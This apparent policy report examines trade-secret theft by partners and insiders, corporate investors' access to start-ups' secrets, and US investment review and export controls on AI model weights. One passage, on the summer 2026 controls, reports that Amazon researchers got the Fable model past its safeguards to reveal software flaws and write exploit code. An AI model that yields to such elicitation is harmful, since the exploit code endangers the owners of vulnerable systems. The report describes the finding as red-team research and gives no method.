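Toshiba and the American company SanDisk shared the cost of making flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards, at Toshiba's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. SanDisk took part of the plant's output, and its engineers worked there alongside Toshiba's. For these reasons, this partnership is the most similar of the four cases to one between an AI developer and a strategic investor.

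In 2008 one of those engineers, Yoshitaka Sugita, copied Toshiba's confidential technical data onto a portable drive. He then moved to Hynix, a South Korean competitor of both companies, and gave it some of the data. The Japanese police arrested him only in March 2014, after Toshiba complained to them. In 2015 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him three million yen.

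Toshiba sued the company, by then called SK Hynix, for about $1.1 billion and settled in December 2014 for $278 million. The two companies also agreed to develop chipmaking technology together. SanDisk filed its own suit and settled the following year.

SanDisk had nothing to gain from the theft, since the data helped its competitor too. Like Amazon with Anthropic, SanDisk had a stake that gave it a reason to protect its partner's secrets, but an engineer about to leave for a better job did not share that reason.

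### Sinovel and its supplier's software

American Superconductor, or AMSC, sold control systems for wind turbines. The software in these systems regulates the flow of electricity from the turbine and keeps the turbine running when grid voltage dips. AMSC's largest customer was Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker that had agreed to buy more than $800 million of its products and services.

Sinovel already had AMSC's software in its turbines, but in a protected form that it could not read or alter. To get around this, it recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, with a contract worth well over a million dollars. In March 2011 Karabasevic downloaded the source code, the human-readable version of the software, from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel stopped accepting AMSC's shipments the same month.

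AMSC's engineers discovered the theft that June, when they found a turbine in China running an unreleased version of the company's software. An Austrian court sentenced Karabasevic to three years, two of them suspended. In January 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel, which later agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. According to the US Justice Department, AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in stock-market value and cut almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

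Technical protection appears to have worked against Sinovel, the customer, which is why it had to recruit one of the supplier's employees. An AI developer could face the same problem even if its partner held only an encrypted copy of a model, because the partner's managers would still know the developer's engineers and could offer one of them a job.

### TSMC's secrets at Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells chipmaking machines to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips. Chen Li-ming worked as an engineer at TSMC before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From 2023 to 2025 Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for secrets that would help Tokyo Electron win orders for TSMC's new two-nanometre process. Tokyo Electron wanted to improve its etching machines, which cut fine patterns into silicon, so that they would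 qualify for the production line.

Chen relied on former colleagues, who logged in to TSMC's database remotely from restaurants or private homes and photographed the screen with their phones, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026). They obtained more than ten confidential documents this way. TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Prosecutors began searches later that month.

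Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee involved in the case and said in August 2025 that its own investigation had not confirmed any leak of confidential information. Prosecutors later found more TSMC secrets in the company's storage. Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee, had deleted Chen's photographs of the documents, but the files had reappeared for unexplained reasons. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that Lu then told Tokyo Electron, which informed the investigators.

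In April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years. On 30 July, the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, the engineer sentenced to six years, making both sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). The other two engineers had not appealed. Lu received a ten-month suspended sentence, and the Supreme Court was still considering Lu's appeal at the end of July.

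The court also held Tokyo Electron responsible for failing to supervise Chen. It suspended the penalty for three years on condition that the company pay NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), two-thirds to TSMC and the rest to the Taiwanese treasury. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any organisational involvement. The judge said that Chen acted mainly to improve "his personal work performance", according to WFTV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*.

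That motive is important for judging partners because a salesperson can gain from stolen information even if the employer hasn't approved the theft. Tokyo Electron depended on TSMC's orders, and its managers would have been foolish to risk them for a dozen documents. An employer that didn't approve a theft may still use the information without asking where it came from.

### Thefts by AI companies' own staff

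In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, mostly between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights. Meanwhile, Ding was setting up an AI company in China.

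Prosecutors said that Ding avoided Google's monitoring by pasting text from confidential documents into a note-taking program, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google suspended Ding's access only after learning in December 2023 that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing as the new company's chief executive. The theft fits the typical pattern CERT describes, since an employee with authorised access took technical work to a new business and the victim learned of it largely through the thief's public activity.

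Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. The accusation is still unproven, and it concerns an employee rather than an investor or host.

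The table compares the cases by whose access the thief used and what the business relationship contributed.

| Case | Whose access | What the business relationship contributed | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | A subcontractor's employee | The access itself | Conviction for attempted espionage, overturned on appeal |
| Toshiba | A partner company's engineer | The access itself | Conviction |
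| Sinovel | The victim's own engineer | A buyer with a motive, money and turbines to run the software | Convictions of the engineer and the company |
| TSMC | The victim's own engineers | A motive for the supplier's salesperson | Four people's convictions final; one appeal pending in July 2026 |
| Google | The victim's own engineer | Nothing | Conviction |
| OpenAI | Allegedly the victim's own engineer | Nothing known | Plea of not guilty |

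Only Khan and Sugita took secrets through access that their employers had received as partners. Sinovel and Chen used the victims' own staff, so stricter limits on what those partners could officially see would not have stopped them. Business relationships can therefore add to the risk both by giving more people access and by giving partners a reason to want the secret and knowledge of whom to ask for it. An AI developer could limit access by withholding files from its investors, but it would still have to guard against investors obtaining secrets through its employees.

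The four cases do not show which way is more common, because they are famous cases and not a sample. Amazon, Google and Microsoft store AI developers' secrets as hosting services, and none of the four cases is a theft by a company in that position.

### How far the cases apply to model weights

Sinovel's theft is the closest parallel to a theft of weights. The source code was a small set of files that one person could download, and it was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its owner. Sinovel already had turbines to run it on, just as a cloud company that stole a model it already served to customers would have everything needed to run it.

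Other thieves would need hardware, but much less than Khan did. Pakistan had to buy or make parts for thousands of centrifuges, and took years to get them working well enough to produce material for a bomb. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of two servers, each with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips. A thief could rent such servers under a false name, although serving millions of users would take far more servers.

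The need for practical know-how also protects weights less than it protects machinery. Someone with a drawing of a centrifuge still has to learn how to balance a rotor that spins tens of thousands of times a minute, and a chipmaker cannot reproduce TSMC's process from a dozen photographed documents. Khan had to find engineers who could solve such problems and suppliers willing to sell to Pakistan. A thief can run a finished AI model without comparable skill, though building a better one would require it.

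On the other hand, weights are harder to steal than documents because they are so much larger. If a photograph of a screen captures 5,000 bytes, copying a two-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs, or almost 13 years at one per second. Ding's method of pasting text into notes would also be impractical. A thief needs a fast connection or a physical drive, and a company that records large transfers has a good chance of noticing either. Khan's employer had no comparable record of which papers he had read or copied.

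Logs help only if someone independent of the thief reads them. Google had records of Ding's uploads but did not act on them for more than a year. None of the thieves in the four partner cases controlled the system that recorded access to the secrets, but a dishonest host might.

AMSC found its stolen software because it could inspect Sinovel's turbines. If a competitor offered a stolen AI model to the public, its developer might recognise it from its answers, particularly its unusual mistakes. But a government could use the model to look for software flaws on an isolated network, and the developer might never see its answers.

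Court cases are also slow compared with the commercial life of a model. Taiwan's courts were quick, but still took a year from TSMC's complaint to the final sentences, and AMSC waited seven years for its settlement. In seven years an AI developer would have replaced the stolen model several times, though a court could still compensate the developer and deter other thieves. A court could do less about someone who used the model to write cyberattacks in the first month, or who passed copies to other governments, as Khan did with centrifuge designs.

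Research methods are more like the secrets in the Toshiba and TSMC cases, because an engineer can capture them in a few photographs or memorize them. Sugita's theft is a better guide than any break-in at a cloud company to the risk from an engineer who spends months inside a partner's research team and then changes jobs.

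## How corporate investors have used start-ups' secrets

A company that invests in a start-up can often learn its secrets just by asking, because founders have to explain their technology and plans to potential investors. It doesn't need to copy data onto a portable drive, as Yoshitaka Sugita did with Toshiba's. If the investor later sells a similar product, the founder may suspect copying, but the investor may have broken no law and may even have had the idea first.

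Most research on this problem concerns corporate venture capital, in which an established company buys a minority stake in a young one.

### When founders accept the risk

An investor will not pay for technology without examining it first, but the examination may reveal enough that the investor no longer needs to pay. A patent eases this problem, because the founder can reveal the invention and still stop others from using it.

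In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) tested whether the risk of corporate investors copying start-ups' inventions prevents investments, using data on 1,646 start-ups that received early funding in the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions weakly, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up if the invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to do so.

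*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. About one round in five included a corporate investor. The best predictor was the founders' need for money, measured by the size of the round. An increase of one standard deviation raised the probability of corporate investment by 10%. Start-ups also took corporate money more often in later rounds, when they had a finished product that was harder to copy or redirect, and in industries where secrecy protected technology well. These effects were smaller, at 4% and 2%. The strength of patent protection made no significant difference.

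Round size may have an effect partly because a large round usually needs more investors of every kind. The figures for patents and secrecy came from a 1994 survey of research managers across whole industries, so they do not measure how well any particular start-up protected its work.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Dushnitsky and Shaver looked at investors in the start-up's own industry, while Katila and colleagues counted corporate investors from any industry. Strong patents may also make founders more willing to accept corporate money and corporations less eager to offer it, leaving little overall effect. Founders also told Katila and colleagues that patents have the drawback of revealing inventions to competitors.

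*Swimming with sharks in Europe* (Colombo and Shafi, 2016) repeated Dushnitsky and Shaver's test on European start-ups and concluded that the institutional setting influences how well legal defences work. It also considered "social defences", which rely on a third party who can punish misconduct. For example, a well-known venture capitalist can keep a dishonest corporation out of later deals. Katila and colleagues had already found that start-ups with well-connected venture capitalists took corporate money more often.

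None of these researchers observed copying. They studied who invested in whom and inferred from the pattern that founders feared it. Copying is also hard to count, because founders who expect it may refuse the investment. If 30 founders out of 100 turn down an investor because they expect to be copied, a count of copying among the other 70 will be low. That count would be a poor guide to what happens to founders who need the money too much to refuse it.

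### What investors learn

*When do incumbents learn from entrepreneurial ventures?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2005) examined American public companies with data from 1969 to 1999. Companies that increased their venture investments later filed more patents. Investors were best placed to benefit if their industry had weak legal protection for intellectual property or if they did enough research of their own to understand what they saw. But a company moving into a new field might increase both its investments and its own research, so the investments did not necessarily cause the extra patents.

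Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies typically set up a venture arm after their own innovation has deteriorated. They invest in start-ups that work on similar technology but have different knowledge, use what the start-ups develop, and close the venture arm when their own innovation recovers. Learning therefore seems to be the main purpose of such investments. The cloud company that told the FTC its AI partnership was a "bridge" to its own competitive model was following the same pattern.

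Researchers often measure what corporate investors learn from start-ups by counting patent citations. A patent cites relevant earlier patents, so if an investor cites a start-up's patents more often after buying a stake, it has probably learned from the start-up. *Inter-organizational knowledge transfer through corporate venture capital investment* (2015), for example, compares companies' venture investments with their patent citations year by year.

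An investor whose patents cite a start-up's patents has not necessarily done anything wrong. Patents are public, and anyone may read them and try to improve on them. Patent examiners also add citations themselves, so the investor's engineers may never have seen the start-up's patent. A company that misused a trade secret would have no patent to cite and a good reason not to publish what it had done. Citations can therefore rise during an honest collaboration, or stay flat while an investor copies secrets. They would be an especially poor measure of whether an investor had copied AI training methods, which developers often keep secret instead of patenting.

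### Amazon and the start-ups it backed

In July 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than two dozen founders, investors and deal advisers thought Amazon had used investments and deal talks to help develop competing products. Several cases involved the Alexa Fund, which Amazon had set up in 2015 to invest in voice technology. The full report appears in Fox Business as *Amazon met with startups about investing, then launched competing products*.

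The fund bought a stake in DefinedCrowd, a company that collected and labelled data for AI, and gained access to its finances and other confidential information. Nearly four years later, Amazon's cloud division launched a service that DefinedCrowd's founder, Daniela Braga, said did almost exactly what her company did. Braga then restricted the fund's access to information and raised enough money from other investors to dilute its stake by 90%.

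In 2016 Amazon's investment fund led an investment in Nucleus, which made a video-calling device for the home. The fund's representatives told the other investors that a firewall separated it from the rest of Amazon. Eight months after the deal, Amazon announced the Echo Show, which did many of the same things, and shops soon stopped ordering Nucleus's device. Amazon said it had told Nucleus about its plans for an Echo with a screen before investing, but several people on Nucleus's side denied this. Amazon paid $5 million to settle the dispute without admitting wrongdoing.

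Amazon had probably started work on the Echo Show before it invested, because eight months is a short time to design and prepare a new consumer device. That makes outright copying less likely. But Nucleus had also given the fund its financial figures and strategic plans, which could help a competitor choose a price or a launch date even if its engineers learned nothing. Nobody outside Amazon could check whether the firewall kept this information from the Echo team.

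Leor Grebler, the inventor of a voice-controlled device called Ubi, showed it to Amazon executives in early 2013, including two who were developing the Echo. He hoped for a purchase or a licence but received neither. Amazon said it was already working on the Echo when the talks began and had told Grebler so. It also said it does not use companies' confidential information to build competing products.

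Other founders had better experiences. The fund invested in the video doorbell maker Ring two years before Amazon bought it, and Ring's founder praised the collaboration. Matthew Hammersley of Novel Effect, which makes a voice-driven storytelling app, accepted the fund's money in 2017 after hearing what had happened to Nucleus. When Amazon asked how the technology worked, he refused to explain it and kept the app off Alexa devices. Amazon said the fund had a strong relationship with Novel Effect.

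### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta's investment in Scale AI worried the start-up's customers more than its founders. Scale employs people to write and label training data, and its customers included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board.

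A developer's orders for training data reveal a lot about its plans. Verdict reported that some of the annotations Scale sold cost up to $100 each. A developer that orders 50,000 of them in organic chemistry evidently thinks its model is weak there and is willing to spend up to $5 million to improve it.

Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news of Scale's deal with Meta, Google was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to leave, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), which carried a Reuters report based on five unnamed people. Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving.

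OpenAI is a less clear example. Its finance chief first said that the company would keep using Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but said this had begun before Meta invested, because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). OpenAI increasingly used other suppliers, but these may also have poor security even if no competitor owns them: hackers later stole data from one of them, Mercor.

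Scale denied that Meta would learn its customers' secrets. *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) says that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information, and that Wang would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, including recusal. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told Bloomberg that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). According to OODA Loop, Meta said the two companies would deepen their joint work on data for AI models.

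These rules could keep Wang out of a board discussion, but he would still know what he had learned about customers' projects while running Scale. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reported that in December 2026 he was both chairman of Scale's board and Meta's chief AI officer. No public evidence shows that Meta obtained a competitor's secrets through Scale.

Scale cut about 14% of its staff a month after the deal, and in December 2026 it cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so they may not have left completely or may have returned. Scale has turned towards selling AI applications to businesses and governments. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that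 Scale expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months.

### Why start-ups still take the money

Founders usually know that a corporate investor wants to learn from them. An executive at a chemical company told Katila and colleagues that investing in a start-up gave the company "a unique window" on a new field. If both sides understand this and the contract allows it, the investor is paying partly for knowledge, as a licensee does, and learning from the start-up is not misappropriation.

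Start-ups can gain a great deal in return. Katila and colleagues cite earlier research which found that start-ups with ties to established companies developed products faster, innovated more and went public sooner. Part of the difference may arise because corporations choose the most promising start-ups, but money, factories and introductions to customers are also useful.

Investors also have reputations to protect. One founder told the researchers that it was important to know how an investor had treated other entrepreneurs. A corporate investor said that, to put founders at ease, it offered ordinary terms, asked for no unusual rights to information and welcomed other corporations as co-investors. Corporations were also more likely to work with start-ups they had worked with before, which suggests that the earlier work had not usually ended in copying.

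But reputation deters misconduct only if other founders hear about it. Amazon and Nucleus agreed not to discuss their settlement, and the public learned of it from people who spoke anonymously. Founders kept accepting the Alexa Fund's money after the report came out. Amazon (2025) said the fund had invested in more than 100 companies, and by then the fund was investing in AI agents and new AI architectures. Founders may have found Amazon's replies convincing, or decided that the money was worth the risk.

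Concern for their reputation also deters investors less as the secret becomes more valuable. Suppose a fund earns $50 million a year from its investments, and a reputation for copying would reduce this by a tenth. Losing $5 million a year might well deter it from copying a product worth $10 million, but not a method worth $5 billion.

### Predictions for AI developers

The studies suggest several things about AI developers and their investors, and some of them have turned out to be wrong.

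| Finding from earlier start-ups | What it suggests for AI | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Founders accept the risk when they need a lot of money | Developers will take money from companies able to copy them | OpenAI and Anthropic both did |
| Weak legal protection discourages investment between competitors | Google would be unlikely to invest in Anthropic | Google invested repeatedly |
| Start-ups are safer if they wait until they have a product | The earliest investors will get the broadest access | Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI in 2019, has broader known rights than Amazon, which first invested in Anthropic in 2023 |
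| Investors with strong research of their own learn the most | Google and Microsoft will learn more than SoftBank | No public measure |
| Companies stop investing when their own innovation recovers | Cloud companies will withdraw as their own models improve | Google committed another $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2026, although its own Gemini models were competitive |

Google's behaviour fits the studies poorly, probably because it wants more from Anthropic than knowledge. It also earns money from Anthropic's computing contracts and from the rising value of its Anthropic shares. A typical corporate investor in the 1990s had no such contract with the start-ups it backed, and the average funding round in Katila and colleagues' sample was only about $4 million.

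Secrecy may also protect an AI developer less than it protected those start-ups, which could keep a method in their own laboratory and show the investor only the product. A developer that trains on its investor's machines and works alongside the investor's engineers can hide less from that investor.

A large stake gives an investor a reason not to copy a start-up's work, but not always a strong one. If Google learned a method that moved $10 billion of value from Anthropic to itself, its 13.4% stake would lose about $1.3 billion, leaving Google about $8.7 billion better off. The stake alone would make copying unprofitable only if Anthropic lost more than about seven and a half times what Google gained. Amazon has less reason than Google to copy Claude, because its own models are less important to its business and it earns more by selling Anthropic's.

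A start-up's bargaining power could matter more than any of this. Katila and colleagues suspected that the most sought-after start-ups were sometimes in a stronger position than the corporations that wanted to invest in them. One founder let a large company resell the start-up's product but refused to let it invest. Similarly, OpenAI reportedly withheld documentation of o1 from Microsoft, despite Microsoft's broad licence. Anthropic now has enough cash to refuse an investor's request for its training methods, but it still needs its investors' chips. It has committed to pay Amazon for computing until 2036, whereas Google could start replacing Scale within a week because other companies sold labelled data.

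## Foreign investors, national-security review and export controls

American law mostly lets a start-up and its investors decide what the investors may learn. The main exception is for foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review their deals, impose conditions and recommend that the president block or undo them. The Commerce Department separately controls exports of sensitive technology, and showing such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export.

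### When a small stake needs review

Until 2018, CFIUS dealt with investments that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress then extended CFIUS's powers to some minority stakes in businesses that work with critical technology, operate certain infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. The Treasury set out the details in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), published in the Federal Register.

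Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a stake of any size in such a business if it gives the foreign investor access to "material nonpublic technical information", a seat or observer's place on the board, the right to nominate a director, or a say in decisions about critical technology beyond voting its shares. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt.

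Technical information here means unpublished knowledge, including methods, that someone would need to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. It does not include financial results. The size of the stake matters little. In the regulation's examples, CFIUS can review a 4% stake that comes with the source code for an oil pipeline's control system, but not a 5% stake whose owner learns only that the company has finished a prototype.

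Suppose a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a country's public money, buys 3% of an American AI developer. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation, the stake would cost $37.5 billion. Suppose also that the developer's models count as critical technology and that the fund's country has no exemption.

| What the fund gets with its 3% | Can CFIUS review the stake? |
|---|---|
| Votes at shareholders' meetings and quarterly accounts | No |
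| A notice that the next model has finished training, without technical details | No |
| Briefings on how the developer trained the model | Yes |
| An observer's seat on the board, even if the fund sees only financial papers | Yes |
| A right to be consulted before the developer licenses its weights | Yes |

A fund with no information rights could therefore own $37.5 billion of the company without a review. This is sensible if the fund really learns nothing, but CFIUS would struggle to find out about an informal briefing.

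Investors can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. *Mandatory declarations*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists the exceptions. A fund in which a foreign government has a large interest must file at least 30 days before completing a deal that gives it a substantial interest in the business, which the rules set at 25%. A 3% stake is far below that, but an investor must also file for a reviewable stake of any size if the business would need a licence to export its critical technology to that investor. Export law therefore determines whether the fund in the example has to report its technical briefings.

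A sovereign fund can also invest in a developer through a venture fund that Americans manage. The venture fund's direct investment may then need no declaration, but the sovereign fund's indirect stake does need one if the managers arrange for the sovereign fund to see the developer's technical information.

### Agreements for defence contractors with foreign owners

The US government has long let foreigners own contractors that handle classified information while keeping that information from the owners. Such a contractor must limit its foreign owner's influence through one of several kinds of agreement that the government accepts.

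A security control agreement suits an investor that does not control the company but is entitled to appoint a director. Under the agreement, the company appoints at least one outside director, an American citizen with a security clearance and no earlier ties to the company or the investor. Directors and managers with clearances form a committee that oversees the protection of classified and export-controlled information.

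A special security agreement lets a foreign owner keep control of the business. The owner can appoint directors, but outside directors must outnumber them, and the company generally needs special permission to work with the most sensitive classified information. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British defence company, operates under such an agreement.

A proxy agreement restricts the foreign owner much more. The owner hands its votes to American citizens approved by the government, who run the company independently. It still collects the profits and decides a few large matters, such as whether to sell or dissolve the business. A voting trust works much the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

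Under these agreements, the company has to plan how it will control technology and monitor electronic communications with its owner, and it must get certain visits approved in advance. Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock resembles a proxy agreement only in separating ownership from votes. It does not restrict visits or technical exchanges between Anthropic's engineers and Amazon's.

Even if an AI developer did classified work, a fund with a 3% stake and no right to appoint a director would call for much less than a proxy agreement. The developer's board could pass a resolution acknowledging the stake and denying the fund access to classified information. No equivalent requirement covers unclassified model weights, though CFIUS can impose similar terms as a condition of approving a deal. The contractor agreements would also need changes to restrict a company that hosts the developer's weights,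 because these agreements control an owner's contact with the contractor and are written for contractors that keep their secrets on their own premises.

### What foreign corporate investors learned from start-ups

The best evidence that minority stakes can carry technology abroad comes from patents. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) examined 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. It identified when a country's corporations first invested in a start-up working on a particular technology, then compared the country's later patents in that technology with its patents in a similar one where they had never invested.

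After the investment, the country's patent applications in the start-up's technology rose by about 17% relative to the comparison technology, and its citations of earlier patents in that technology rose by about 31%. The two technologies had not differed significantly in the five years before. The investing corporations also became nearly twice as likely in any given year to cite the start-up's own patents.

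The increase in patents was 23% in fields that rely heavily on academic research, compared with 11% elsewhere. *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024) also reports that knowledge flows appeared greater in fields containing patents that the US government had ordered to be kept secret. The effects for Chinese investors were two to three times as large as for the whole sample, but the data included few Chinese investments, most of them recent.

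These are correlations, and a country might start investing in a technology and researching it for the same reason, such as a new government programme. The researchers also compared each investing country with one that had not invested in the same technology, and got similar results. That rules out a worldwide surge of interest in the technology as the explanation, but not a national programme in the investing country. As in other citation studies, the investors may only have read the start-ups' public patents.

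The study also gives a reason to welcome foreign investment. Start-ups patented more in technologies that attracted more foreign corporate investment, perhaps because it paid for work that American investors would not support. In the researchers' economic model, American consumers did best when barriers to such investment were cut by about half. Higher barriers were better only if the security threat cost a great deal (2.3% of GDP in the researchers' example). The model averages over start-ups in every field, so it is a poor guide to policy on a company whose product could help people attack computer systems.

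### Export controls on weights

An AI developer can send its weights abroad in a few hours, and until January 2025 no export rule dealt specifically with them. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that developers would need a licence to send these weights anywhere abroad, except to low-risk destinations and approved users that met security conditions.

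The AI Diffusion Rule applied to models that had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations to train. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best of these. The rule could also apply to weights produced abroad, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Otherwise, a company could have avoided it by training its model in another country on American chips.

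Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would withdraw and replace the rule. As of mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026), Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule but had never formally removed it from the regulations. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule.

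Because the rule's withdrawal is unfinished, it is unclear whether CFIUS would treat model weights as critical technology. CFIUS's definition includes items that Commerce controls for reasons of regional stability, and the rule put model weights in that category. Under that definition, a closed model above the threshold may still be critical technology, and a fund that receives briefings on how to train it may have to file a declaration. But CFIUS could decide that a control nobody enforces does not count. A developer that also designs advanced chips would probably have critical technology either way, because Commerce still controls chip technology.

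### The controls on Anthropic's models in summer 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

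Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had set this off. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software flaws that the model's safeguards should have kept it from revealing and, in one case, to write code to exploit a flaw. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that Amazon took the finding to the White House, though by some accounts Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The researchers tested Fable after its release, so they apparently needed only an ordinary user's access, but Amazon, unlike other users, had the White House's attention.

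Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers doubted that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. Commerce had earlier said that potential access to technology was not the same as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might use distillation to copy much of the model's ability from its answers. The House had voted in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

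Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would barely affect Anthropic's customers, but it would affect foreign researchers at the company who work with the weights directly, as well as foreign engineers at a cloud host. For example, an Amazon engineer in Seattle who is an Indian citizen on a temporary visa might need a licence to open a file that an American colleague could open without one.

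Amazon keeps the weights of at least one Claude model in Tokyo and Ireland. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described the weights of leading American models as staying in the United States while customers abroad use them remotely, but this is no longer true of every model. If Commerce enforced a worldwide licence requirement, Anthropic and Amazon would need a licence or an exception for the copies in Tokyo and Ireland.

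As of December 2026, American developers do not appear to need a licence to export a file merely because it contains the weights of a powerful closed model. The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement is dormant, and the order against Anthropic has ended. Older controls still restrict exports to embargoed countries, listed companies and military-intelligence users, and Commerce could send another letter without warning. Advanced chips need a licence for many more destinations than weights do, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, so the government has more control over the hardware that runs the weights than over the weights themselves.

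### Gulf money and Stargate UAE

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also one of the original funders of Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build data centres in the United States. One of MGX's founding partners is G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both companies. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, invested in Anthropic in September 2025.

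Before Anthropic took this money, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in a memo to staff, which Wired published in July 2025. He opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because doing so would give authoritarian governments power over a crucial technology, but he considered a purely financial stake acceptable. He worried that investors might later use the prospect of more money to press for data centres, and proposed refusing if they asked. CFIUS rules similarly distinguish between money and access, but they do not cover such pressure unless the investor also has formal rights.

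OpenAI has taken money from Gulf investors and agreed to a data centre in the Gulf. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, would operate. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The site is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the same month.

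The US government has published conditions for the campus, mostly in general terms. American companies are to run the data centres, and the two governments reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The White House said the UAE had promised strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, provided that G42 met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements.

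In these announcements, neither the government nor OpenAI named the models that may run in Abu Dhabi or said whether OpenAI may train new ones there. The chip licences may restrict either use, since Commerce can attach conditions to them. If they don't, the choice seems to be OpenAI's. The approved chips could hold its models. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of eight GB300s, so 35,000 of them could hold more than 4,000 copies.

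The weights of closed American models were probably in the UAE before Stargate UAE opened. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its own chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It had obtained US export licences for those chips after meeting the government's security requirements, which are not public.

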